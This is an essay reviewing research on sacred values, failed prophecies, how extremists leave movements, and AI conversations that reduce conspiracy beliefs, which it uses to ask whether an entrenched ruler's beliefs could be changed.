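The experiments with Robert suggest that turning a taboo trade into a tragic one is another way to get agreement. Tetlock tried this with the sale of organs for transplant. People softened their opposition if he convinced them that the sales would save lives that would otherwise be lost, that the poor would get help to buy organs, and that nobody would have to sell one out of desperation. With lives at stake on both sides, supporting the sales no longer meant putting money above the human body.

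People may also be more willing to accept a trade if it is presented as a way to prevent a loss. According to *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), some people are more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to achieve a gain. They might refuse to clear a forest to make a town richer but agree to clear it to save the town from bankruptcy. Almost any gain can be described as an avoided loss, so both honest negotiators and demagogues can use this framing.

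Not all changes of wording work, however. Tanner and Medin, in a paper also called *Protected Values*, described the same environmental outcomes positively to some participants and negatively to others. The wording strongly affected the choices of people with few protected values, but not those of people with strong ones, who in effect noticed that the outcomes were the same. The organ sales differ because Tetlock gave people new reasons, including protections for the poor that they might not have assumed. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which draws on surveys of Israelis and Palestinians and interviews with their leaders, also offers hope that reframing can help resolve such conflicts.

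### Compromise without a change of values

Tetlock persuaded some people to accept organ sales by appealing to their belief that life is sacred, which they continued to hold. Similarly, a settler who is less angry about a deal after a Palestinian concession may want the land as much as before, and none of these experiments included a follow-up months later to check. Baron and Leshner themselves note that a value can remain strong after someone admits an exception to it, because it may still take a very large benefit to justify giving it up.

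This hardly matters for peace negotiators, since a settlement can hold between people who still want incompatible things. It matters much more for a ruler nobody can remove. Such a ruler might spare a religious minority because an adviser has convinced him that killing them would dishonour his god. They would be safer, but his beliefs about them would be unchanged, and another adviser could offer a different reading of what honour requires.

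A deeper change might be possible where a value depends on a mistaken belief, as with the cruelty of the theocrat Althaus and colleagues imagine. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron thinks people's goals for others' behaviour often depend on such beliefs. But he also thinks many opponents of human cloning would still oppose it if every practical objection disappeared, in which case their value never depended on the reasons they gave.

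What people hold sacred does change over longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues mention that feudal lords' sacred land eventually became something capitalists could buy. They also mention a change in the other direction, when paying someone else to do one's military service became unacceptable between the American Civil War and the First World War. That took about fifty years, long enough for most of the adults who had accepted the practice to die.

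## What believers do when events refute a prophecy

Sects that predict that the world will end on a particular day are a good test of whether people drop a refuted belief, as Habryka expects, or explain the evidence away, because once the day has passed, nobody can seriously deny that the world still exists.

The best-known case is Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that the failure of the prophecy made committed members surer of their beliefs and keener to recruit.

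Their explanation was *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. Someone who has given up a career for a prophecy will find it painful to conclude that the prophecy was false. Recruiting eases the discomfort, because a belief seems more plausible when more people share it. Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When the Bombs Drop*, list five conditions under which Festinger and his colleagues expected this to happen:

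1. People hold the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how they act.
2. They have made commitments because of it that they cannot undo.
3. It is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Undeniable evidence shows that the predicted event did not happen.
5. Other believers support them.

Believers feel pressure from their commitments to keep the belief and from the evidence to give it up. Festinger and his colleagues thought that a believer without support from others would give it up.

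According to the book, Martin's group behaved as predicted. It turned away most reporters before the flood was due. Early on the 21st, after the saucers had failed to arrive at several appointed times, Martin announced a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. Members then contacted the press themselves to share the news.

### What the researchers' notes show

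This account has looked much weaker since *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compared it with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time.

In April 1954 Martin was already writing down messages that told her to gather followers, although Festinger and his colleagues described little recruiting before the prophecy failed, apart from a brief effort in August and September. Charles Laughead, a physician, and his wife Lillian became her most important followers. He publicized one of her messages in a magazine in May, and in August he sent editors a letter about the flood that also announced a book of her teachings. *Roundhouse* magazine printed the letter in September, though Festinger and his colleagues wrote that apparently nobody had published it.

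The psychologists also judged similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The psychologists included him in their account of a group that made little effort to recruit. On 18 December, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they used this as an example of how hard the group was now trying to recruit.

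The researchers influenced the group far more than they admitted. Martin told Riecken, whom members called Brother Henry, that he was "the favorite son of the Most God." When the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead told him how much he had sacrificed for the cause and that he could not return to his old life. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened, began writing, and produced the message about the world being spared.

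Laughead's speech looks like a clear example of dissonance, but he was also trying to comfort an observer he thought had a special spiritual role. Another observer, Liz Williams, claimed to have dreamed that a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took this as independent confirmation. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the membership. Dawson (1999) had already reported critics' complaint that the evidence was hard to trust because there were so many social scientists among the followers.

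The group soon broke up. Martin fled Chicago because people were threatening to have her committed to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight for custody of their children. Festinger and his colleagues blamed these legal troubles for ending the movement, but Kelly thinks its members had stopped believing. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra, and none of the 24 volumes they compiled from her teachings defends the prophecy or the message that replaced it.

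### Whether Kelly overstates his case

Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that the authors knew it. His evidence of early recruiting is strong for the spring and summer but weaker for 18 and 19 December. The saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so a defender of the book could argue that the recruiting on those days was a response to disappointment.

The evidence that Martin and the Laugheads stopped believing is also less clear than Kelly suggests. He found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted. Charles Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly treats this as backing down, but it is also a way of saying that the prophecy came true after all. Martin's later silence may show that she no longer believed in the flood, or only that it embarrassed her. As for dishonesty, the notes show that the psychologists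 knew about the early recruiting and their own interference and left much of it out. That is serious misconduct, but they may still have believed their conclusion.

The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly anticipates this objection, arguing that such beliefs were common in their circles and didn't depend on the prophecy, so keeping them doesn't show that people cling to refuted beliefs. That is a fair standard for judging the book, but what Martin kept matters a lot to the question of whether leaders can be corrected. She gave up a factual belief about a flood while keeping the doctrine that higher beings spoke through her, which was the source of her authority.

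### Other dates that passed

Hardyck and Braden (1962) studied a Pentecostal group, the Church of the True Word, after a nuclear attack it expected had failed to happen. As Balch and colleagues summarize the study, 135 believers entered fallout shelters and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. They then said that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn an apathetic world. They still believed that war was imminent, but they made no attempt to win converts. Kelly cites this as a failure to find either lasting conviction or recruiting, but on this summary only the recruiting was missing. (The 32 who left the shelters early may have felt differently.)

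Balch and colleagues began following a small Baha'i sect in Montana about a month before the catastrophe it had predicted. Its leader, Leland Jensen, a chiropractor, announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980 and kill a third of humanity within an hour. He wrote that any religion unable to name the day and hour lacked divine guidance. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters, and some had gone deeply into debt to build them. The researchers judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions.

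Jensen first moved the date to 7 May, which inspired little enthusiasm. When that day also passed, he suggested 22 or 23 May, and as far as the researchers could tell, nobody believed him. He later admitted that he had been "grasping at straws." While he was revising the dates, he also offered several explanations, including that Noah had been wrong the first time too and that the Soviet Union had launched an armed satellite at the predicted moment.

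About 80 people attended the last feast before the predicted date of the war. Only 36 believers came to the next one, on 16 May. Jensen urged them to teach as never before, but nobody took any of the books he had brought to hand out. Although attendance fell to 11 by late September, the researchers found only four defectors among the genuine believers in Missoula, where Jensen lived. The rest still professed belief in him, though they talked less about his predictions and more about living by Baha'i principles. Outside Montana, almost everyone left. By 1982 teaching had gradually resumed, but the active following was still small.

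Zygmunt, a scholar of religion, lists three ways believers can rescue a failed prophecy: they can say that they got the date wrong, blame someone for interfering, or claim that the prophecy came true, at least in part. Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) adopts and extends this list. Jensen changed the date twice, and he also said that the worldwide news coverage on 29 April had fulfilled a verse in Revelation about an angel pouring a bowl into the air.

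Melton thinks groups most often end up claiming that the prophecy came true invisibly. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a holy child named Shiloh. She showed signs of pregnancy, which several doctors confirmed, but no child came and she died soon afterwards. Her follower George Turner said that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of her followers stayed. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and lost his credibility when Shiloh did not appear. The next leader, John Wroe, said only that the child would come after an indefinite period of testing.

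The Millerites expected Christ to return in 1844. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that the movement had virtually disappeared by the following spring. Melton replies that several million Millerites are alive today, by which he means members of the Adventist churches that grew out of the movement. The largest of these churches, the Seventh-day Adventists, came to teach something no one could check, that Christ had begun a new phase of his work in heaven in 1844.

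The Jehovah's Witnesses have also survived several failed dates, though they didn't respond to each one by recruiting harder. According to Kelly, Zygmunt (1970) found that failed predictions reduced their recruiting, and Singelenberg (1989) found similar harm among Dutch Witnesses after a prediction for 1975. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, traces the organization's calculations through four periods and argues that it doesn't regard prophecy as a prediction that can fail. On that view, members had misunderstood the Bible, which was never wrong.

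### Do most groups survive?

Melton concludes that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails" and that such tests usually strengthen a group. Dawson is more critical of Festinger but agrees that many groups survive. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues instead that the groups in the published case studies most often came to an end.

Scholars disagree partly about what happened to the groups. In his article on Festinger, Kelly reports that of five groups Melton presents as survivors, two broke up immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of another. Melton and Dawson also both count Martin's group as a survivor.

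A more general problem is *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted because the others are harder to find. A sect that survives its prophecy has members to interview and a history to tell, while one that collapses may leave only a few newspaper cuttings. Suppose 100 sects predict the end of the world, and 80 of them collapse when it doesn't come. If researchers hear about 90% of the survivors but only 10% of the others, their books will describe 18 survivors and 8 failures:

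| | All sects | Sects researchers hear about |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | 20 | 18 |
| Collapsed | 80 | 8 |
| Share that survived | 20% | 69% |

A reader of the books would conclude that most sects survive, although four in five do not. Collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't correct the error, since the figure would still be 69% with 1,000 sects. Researchers would have to choose the groups before the predicted date, as Festinger and Balch did. Martin's group dissolved and Jensen's shrank, which supports Kelly, but two groups are far too few to estimate a rate.

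Even if we knew the correct rate of collapse after a failed prophecy, we would not know how many sects collapsed because of it, since small sects often collapse anyway. Kelly himself quotes a historian who says that local UFO groups came and went quickly, some within a few months. Suppose 80 out of 100 sects collapse after a failed prophecy, but 75 would have collapsed without ever naming a date. The failed prophecy would then account for only five of the collapses, and calling it "fatal" would be misleading.

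Kelly also argues that groups do better after a failure if their prophecies rest on a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, than if they rest on a new revelation or a leader's psychic powers. This fits several of the cases. Jensen's followers could fall back on Baha'i teachings more than a century old, and the Millerites still had the Bible, but Martin's followers had little besides her word that a flood was coming. A political movement with a revered founder and classic texts is in this respect more like the Millerites than like Martin's group.

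### Dissonance outside the sects

Most of the evidence for cognitive dissonance comes from experiments, so the theory does not depend on Martin's group. In an *induced-compliance* experiment, people write an essay defending a position they oppose. Some feel free to refuse, and others feel they have no choice. Those who feel free can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so according to the theory they should feel more dissonance and shift their opinion further towards the essay's position.

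Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Feeling free to refuse made no significant difference to people's opinions. Those who argued against their own view ended up closer to the opposing position than those who wrote about something neutral, but thinking of arguments, rather than dissonance, may have persuaded them. This is a serious failure for one of the theory's most popular experiments, though the study didn't test other ways of producing dissonance.

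In *Cognitive dissonance and journalism*, the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones respond to a New Yorker article that questioned the theory. They argue that many other studies support it, including research on difficult decisions and on information that contradicts people's beliefs. They add that Festinger never said refuted beliefs always grow stronger or stay strong forever, and that he set out exact conditions for his prediction. They are right about the theory, since people can also get rid of dissonance by dropping the belief. But their reply doesn't resolve the problem with the prediction about prophecies, because Jensen's sect met the conditions and did the opposite.

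We can probably learn little about fanatics from these experiments, because the students only wrote one essay, while a fanatic may have spent thirty years persecuting people for holding the opposite view.

### When there is no date and the leader controls the news

Most ideologies don't name a day on which events could refute them. *The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026), a study of oracles in the Greek historian Herodotus, argues that events can refute only a specific expectation based on one reading of a prophecy, never the prophecy itself. Southcott's movement seems to have learned from bad experience to avoid specific expectations, and Jensen learned this too. After his third date, he refused to name even an approximate time and said that the war would wait until the sect had recruited 144,000 people. His followers could then attribute each further year without a war to their own failure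 to recruit enough people.

A party that promises a classless society someday has set no deadline that could prove it wrong. If it does name a date, it may survive missing it, as the Soviet Communist Party did after promising in 1961 to have largely built communism by 1980. Many religious beliefs make no predictions that anyone could see fail. Althaus and colleagues imagine a theocrat who thinks that his guards' crimes send women to hell, and no event on earth could show him that they don't.

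How soon believers hear an explanation, and from whom, probably matters too. Balch and colleagues think this is why Jensen's followers lost heart while the members of the other two groups proclaimed victory. Martin was in the same house as most of her followers and explained the failure within hours. The True Word shelters had an intercom, so leaders could answer doubts as they came up. Jensen's followers were scattered over four states, he had no plan for reaching them, and his explanations spread slowly by word of mouth.

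This theory relies on three groups that differed in many other ways, and in one of them, Martin's, Riecken helped bring about the quick explanation. The theory is still plausible and suggests that rulers are much better placed than prophets to explain away a failure. A government that owns the broadcasters can give everyone the same explanation within minutes. It can also hide the failure and punish people who mention it. Its citizens may keep professing belief for years after losing it, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the explanation had worked.

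There is little evidence on whether a failed prophecy changes a leader's mind, which is a separate question from whether the leader keeps followers. Martin and Jensen both gave up the dates they had predicted, and Jensen knew that no bombs had fallen. But Martin still claimed to speak for higher beings, and Jensen still claimed to be a figure promised in the Bible. An honest AI adviser could tell a ruler that his prediction had failed, but it would also have to persuade him that the failure counted against his authority to make predictions.

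## How and why people leave extremist movements

In a talk at the Wilson Center, the psychologist John Horgan distinguished *disengagement*, which means ceasing to take part in an extremist movement, from *deradicalization*, which means giving up its beliefs. When the bombs that Leland Jensen had predicted did not fall, many of his followers in Missoula stopped coming to his feasts but still said they believed in him. Researchers on terrorism would say they had disengaged without deradicalizing.

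For *Addicted to Hate* (2017), Simi, Blee and colleagues interviewed a man they call Carter, who had left a white supremacist paramilitary compound. He said it took him less than two years to learn to hate and nine years to unlearn it. His group was Christian, and for years he could not read the Bible without seeing the group's racist interpretation, so he stopped reading it.

The leaders of the Gama'a Islamiyya, an Egyptian militant group, renounced the doctrine behind their violence but continued to lead the group. Altier and Boyle (2019), in *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release*, report that some terrorists only feign belief because they want friendship, fame, money or excitement.

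### Why people leave

In *Why They Leave*, Altier, Boyle and colleagues (2017) studied 87 English-language autobiographies by former members of religious, nationalist, far-left and far-right terrorist groups. According to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, the books date from 1912 to 2011 and describe 170 occasions on which someone stopped taking part for a sustained period. The researchers compared people who chose to leave with people who had no choice, for example because they went to prison.

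Researchers divide the reasons for leaving into push factors, which are bad experiences inside the group, and pull factors, which are attractions outside it, such as a job, a marriage or an amnesty. Push factors were more common. People mostly left because they had burned out or were disillusioned with the group's strategy, leaders, other members or their own daily tasks. Fear of becoming a victim of violence was one of the least common reasons.

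Loss of faith in the ideology played a role in 29% of decisions to leave. Altier and Boyle say that only 16% of people who walked away did so because they had lost faith, but this lower figure probably leaves out cases where it was a minor reason. Either way, most people left for some other reason. Some of them may have lost their beliefs later, as Carter did, so it doesn't follow that most kept them for good.

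People who write memoirs are also unusual, and they want readers to think well of them. Calling one's leaders corrupt is easier than admitting that one spent ten years killing for a mistake, so the books may understate how often members stopped believing in the cause. The books also contain little about members who were just as disillusioned but stayed. These gaps are hard to fill because former extremists' own accounts are sometimes the only evidence of why they left, as Dalgaard-Nielsen points out in a review of research on leaving.

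Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan, in *Turning away from terrorism*, draw on the investment model, which psychologists first developed to explain why people stay in romantic relationships. Roughly,

commitment = satisfaction + investments − alternatives.

Disappointment lowers a member's satisfaction, and friends, family or work outside the group improve their alternatives to staying. Investments are whatever a person would lose by leaving, such as years of effort, comrades and a reputation. Charles Laughead, who told Festinger's observer that he couldn't afford to doubt, had large investments and poor alternatives. Belief is only one of the things that can affect satisfaction, so a person may leave a movement whose doctrine they accept or stay in one whose doctrine they doubt.

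Less committed believers were more likely to mention pull factors. Perhaps weak belief made them more willing to take a job or start a family, or perhaps the job or family had weakened their belief.

### Reactions that outlast the belief

Simi and colleagues interviewed 89 former members of American white supremacist groups, 68 men and 21 women. They spent at least four hours with each person, and more than eight with some. None of the interviewees still identified with the movement, but 74 described leaving as substantially difficult, 62 reported urges to return to hate or some kind of relapse, and 35 called hate an addiction.

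Some of these reactions were slight. Teddy still got goose bumps when he saw swastikas in war films. Brent, who had married an African American woman, still enjoyed neo-Nazi rock music, "except for the lyrics". Others were more serious. Bonnie, who had left recently, got into an argument over a fast-food order. She shouted racist abuse at the woman serving her and gave a Nazi salute on her way out, but was ashamed afterwards.

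Jackson had left the movement more than 15 years earlier and become a civil rights activist. When he learned that his daughter was seeing a Latino man, he shouted at her about bloodlines until she cried. It took him about half an hour to realise what he had done.

Simi and colleagues recruited some participants through other former members, so the sample does not represent everyone who leaves. They also warn that memories change and that calling hate an addiction can relieve people of responsibility. But Jackson and Bonnie had little to gain by telling these stories, and both rejected what they had done once they calmed down.

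On this evidence, a person can sincerely change their values and still act on the old ones when angry. Friends, employers and the law limit the damage that most people can do in half an hour of anger. A reformed ruler who commanded AI-run police would need some way to delay his own orders until he had calmed down.

### Rehabilitation programmes

Many governments run programmes for imprisoned extremists, but it is hard to find out whether they work. Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?*, found no agreement even on what would count as success. Tore Bjørgo and Horgan complained that most governments release only the data they find convenient (quoted in a review for the Association for the Study of the Middle East and Africa, 2010).

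In *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2017), Webber, Chernikova and colleagues report what they call the first empirical assessment of a deradicalisation programme. It was for former members of the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka from 1983 until the army defeated them in 2009. The researchers think a violent movement gives its members a sense of personal significance, so people need another source of it before they will give up the ideology. The programme offered psychological counselling, mentoring by successful Tamils such as athletes and film stars, and classes in subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics.

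Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* describes a study of 490 detainees in the full programme and 111 who received a minimal version. At the beginning and end of a year, the detainees answered five questions about support for violent extremism and 11 about shame, humiliation and insignificance. Support for extremism fell further among those in the full programme. According to the McCain Institute, a reduced sense of insignificance was also associated with lower support for extremism and less nostalgia for life in the Tigers.

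In a second study, 179 released fighters were less extreme than 144 Tamils who had never joined the uprising.

The comparison group makes this better evidence than most, but detainees have a reason to give moderate answers, and those in the full programme had more chances to learn which answers the staff liked. In the second study, nobody had measured the two groups' views before the programme, and fighters who had just lost a war may already have been more tired of violence than civilians were. The defeat also left the Tigers' cause with little prospect of success, so the same classes might have less effect on people who still expect to win.

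Participants who stayed in touch with other former fighters were more extreme than those who did not. Old comrades may have helped sustain their belief in the ideology, or people who still believed in it may have preferred each other's company.

### How many go back

Vande Velde and Mine (2026), in *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium*, followed 407 people convicted of terrorism offences between 2006 and 2024. Only ten were later convicted of terrorism again, in line with the rates of 1% to 5% that most studies find. In total, 76 committed a new offence of any kind, and for more than half of them the first was a traffic violation. The risk of any new offence was fairly steady for five years and then fell sharply.

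The memoirs give very different figures:

| Sample | What counts as going back | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 407 people convicted in Belgium | A new terrorism conviction | 2.5% |
| The same 407 people | Any new conviction | 18.7% |
| Memoirs, 82 departures that ended in prison | Taking part in terrorism again | 64% |
| Memoirs, voluntary departures | Taking part in terrorism again | 58% |
| Memoirs, 12 departures after the group's defeat | Taking part in terrorism again | 66% |

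Part of the gap comes from counting departures instead of people. If nine people leave for good and a tenth leaves ten times, returning after all but the last, only 10% of the people ever return, but nine of the 19 departures (47%) end in a return. Altier and Boyle's 85 memoir authors had 185 separate periods of involvement, so there were 100 returns, and at least 15 of these were somebody's second or later return.

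The memoirs also cover long stretches of life and include returns that never reached a court. Most of the memoirists had no parole officer. Belgian criminal records, by contrast, don't show who was still in prison and unable to reoffend. Vande Velde and Mine also excluded 208 people convicted in their absence, because some had probably died or gone abroad, where Belgian officials would be unlikely to learn of new offences.

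The Belgian figures probably better predict what a supervised offender will do, but we can learn little from them about what he believes. Someone who thinks the police are reading his messages may behave well for years without changing his mind. After his release from prison in 2018, Usman Khan took part in a British government programme, and some people considered him a "poster boy" for rehabilitation. In November 2019 he killed two people near London Bridge. *Doing it again* (Hacker and Pisoiu, 2024) examined jihadi attacks in Europe between 2014 and 2022 and found that attacks by people with earlier terrorism offences caused more casualties and were more likely to escape the authorities' notice beforehand.

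*Returning to the Fight*, a later analysis of the autobiographies, found that people were more likely to go back to terrorism if they held radical beliefs or had ties to people still involved. Once the researchers took these into account, marriage, children and jobs gave little protection, at least in the short term. So a family and a job may not be enough to keep someone from returning if they keep their old friends and ideology.

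### A movement that revised its doctrine

In the 1990s the Gama'a Islamiyya was the largest group in an insurgency that, according to Dawn, killed 1,200 people and aimed to set up a strict Islamic order in Egypt. Its members attacked tourists and Coptic Christians. In April 1996 they killed 18 tourists at a hotel near the pyramids.

On 5 July 1997 a member of Egypt's Gama‘a Islamiyya who was on trial before a military court read out a declaration renouncing all violence. First Things' *Can Islamists Reject Violence?* reports that six of the group's imprisoned leaders had signed it. Some members promised to fight on, and later that year members massacred 58 foreign tourists at Luxor. But the leaders kept to their declaration, and MERIP's *What Does the Gama‘a Islamiyya Want Now?* (2010) counts more than 20 books in which they explained their "revisions". A press digest by Dialogue Across Borders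 records that in 2002 they apologized to the Egyptian people for their crimes.

They changed much more than their tactics. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Egyptian Gama’a al-Islamiyya’s Public Relations Campaign*, Nageh Ibrahim, the group's chief theorist, said they had rejected their extreme positions on the Egyptian government, on Christians and on several points of theology. They also condemned al-Qaeda, and *Egyptian Islamist Group Drops Guns, Turns to Print* reports that they gave up the idea that taking state power was the key to making Egypt more devout. So they changed their policy, an important factual belief and parts of their doctrine, but they seem to have kept the basic value, since they still wanted a devout Egypt.

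Goerzig (2019), in *Deradicalization Through Double-Loop Learning*, explains the change with a model from research on organizations. In single-loop learning, people who fail try another method. In double-loop learning, they also question the assumptions behind the method. A militant group whose bombings fail might choose new targets (single-loop) or ask whether God ever permitted the bombings (double-loop). Goerzig thinks the Gama'a managed double-loop learning, while al-Qaeda's replies to the group show only single-loop learning.

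The obvious suspicion is that the leaders were trying to get out of prison. They expected this objection and denied it in one of their booklets, as a review published by Al Mesbar describes. The denial proves little, and neither do the books' sales, since the government supported the publication of at least one of them, as Cimino (2002), in *Jihad being renounced in Egypt?*, reports. What the group did after the fall of President Hosni Mubarak in 2011 is more informative. According to the English edition of the group's *Initiative to Stop the Violence*, it founded a political party that year and held thirteen seats in parliament in 2012. If the renunciation had been a trick to placate Mubarak, the group no longer needed it. (Elections had also become a much easier way to gain influence than fighting.)

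In *De-radicalization of Jihadists*, Ashour attributes deradicalization to a combination of charismatic leaders, state repression, social interaction and selective inducements. At a Carnegie Endowment (2009) event, however, he said that repression usually makes groups more radical, and that the Gama'a was a notable exception. He also said that deradicalization works best when it begins inside the group, with clerics and other outsiders in a supporting role. Members could listen to the leaders who had taken them to war, even if they would have ignored a government preacher.

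When a whole group lays down its arms, its members rarely return to fighting, according to *Returning to the Fight*. One likely reason is that their friends have stopped too, so nobody is left to invite them back and they don't have to choose between their comrades and a peaceful life.

### What would reach a ruler

It is encouraging that the Gama'a's leaders, who had built their lives on a religious doctrine and sent people to kill for it, still revised it in public. A ruler whose followers revere him could do the same, and he might meet less resistance than they did because he controls the state. But the Gama'a's leaders reconsidered in prison, after losing, and Khmer Rouge leaders such as Khieu Samphan gave up their fight only long after they had lost power. After lock-in, nobody could imprison a ruler or remove him from power.

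Disappointment, the most common reason for leaving, would also affect a ruler differently. Ordinary members become disillusioned with the people above them, but a ruler has nobody above him. If his subordinates disappoint him, he can replace them and blame them for his doctrine's failures. He could still lose faith in his strategy, but only if somebody tells him it is failing. Officials like the party chief of Ryazan, who promised Khrushchev three times as much meat, have good reasons not to tell him.

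The investment model also gives reason to doubt that a ruler will leave his movement. His investments include everything he has done for the cause, and his alternatives may be exile, trial or death. While he can still lose power, other governments could improve those alternatives by offering him safety abroad. The memoirs are weak evidence that this offer would tempt an opportunist more than a committed believer.

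Even if a ruler burned out, his subjects might not benefit much. A bomber who burns out stops planting bombs, whatever he still believes, so disengagement is enough to protect his potential victims. A burned-out ruler could retire and leave AI systems to enforce his orders. His subjects would then need him to change his beliefs, and burnout alone does not change them.

That leaves contact with people who think differently. Simi and colleagues argue that members of closed movements lose touch with outsiders, which makes their ties inside the movement more intense and influential. Life in a palace could have the same effect on a ruler, since his friends and relatives usually depend on him. He can meet any outsider he likes, but those who want another invitation or fear for their safety have reason to flatter him. An AI adviser would not have these reasons and could argue with him for as long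 as he allowed it, though argument may not change entrenched beliefs at all.

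## Whether conversation with an AI system changes entrenched beliefs

The best-known evidence that an AI can argue people out of entrenched beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Many psychologists thought facts were nearly useless against conspiracy theories, because people believe the theories to meet a need, such as feeling in control. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts had used facts that were too general. Two people who believe the same theory may rely on different evidence, and a standard leaflet may not address the evidence that either of them relies on.

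Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, summarized the theory in a short statement, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then received the participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to argue the participant out of the belief. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, the participant rated the statement again. A control group had a similar conversation about a neutral topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

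In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. In the first experiment, belief had not recovered at follow-ups 10 days and two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

This is a large effect for eight minutes of conversation, but only 27% of the believers who argued with the AI in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was also smaller for people who considered the theory important to their worldview. Among those who gave it the highest importance, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. These participants probably resemble fanatics more than the others do, and the interval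 is consistent with anything from almost no effect to one nearly as large as the average in the second experiment.

In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a corrected dataset with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The average reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The main finding therefore looks sound, but some of the figures above come from the original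 analysis and may change a little.

### What does the persuading

*Just the facts* describes an experiment in which 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the conversation. Belief fell whether or not participants knew that the AI was meant to change their minds. It also fell when the AI offered information without otherwise trying to persuade them. The only version that failed required the AI to persuade people without giving counterevidence. Participants who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, roughly a willingness to look for evidence against one's own views, changed their minds more.

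Whether the arguments come from a machine seems to matter little. In an experiment with 955 people, reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the AI reduced belief even when participants thought it was human. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* concludes that compelling messages matter most. If so, a fanatic who would never talk to a machine might still respond to its arguments when someone he trusts repeats them.

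An AI that relies on evidence should be less persuasive when little evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, the AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the event by about 7 points relative to an unrelated conversation, roughly half the effect on older theories. It did better than a static list of the known facts by about 6 points. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was public about the gunman, the AI relied more on urging caution and asking people what would change their minds.

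Some participants later answered questions about a new event. Those who had argued with the AI about the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely than others to think that the truth about a second would stay hidden, but those who had argued with it about Kirk were no less suspicious about a later attack on a Mormon church. The conversations about Kirk also did not reduce support for political violence, but average support was already only about 12 points out of 100, so we can infer little from this about people who favour violence.

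### Political opinions

Conspiracy theories are factual beliefs, whereas a ruler's opinions about policy also depend on what he wants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points.

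Two techniques did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and shares their own. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes to reach fanatics through their sacred values, but most people don't hold most British policy issues sacred. Reframing might still work better than facts on issues that people do hold sacred.

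Giving the model information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added less than one point. This qualifies the explanation that Costello, Pennycook and Rand gave for their results. An AI may need to answer the objections people raise during a conversation, but it seems to gain little from being told about those people beforehand.

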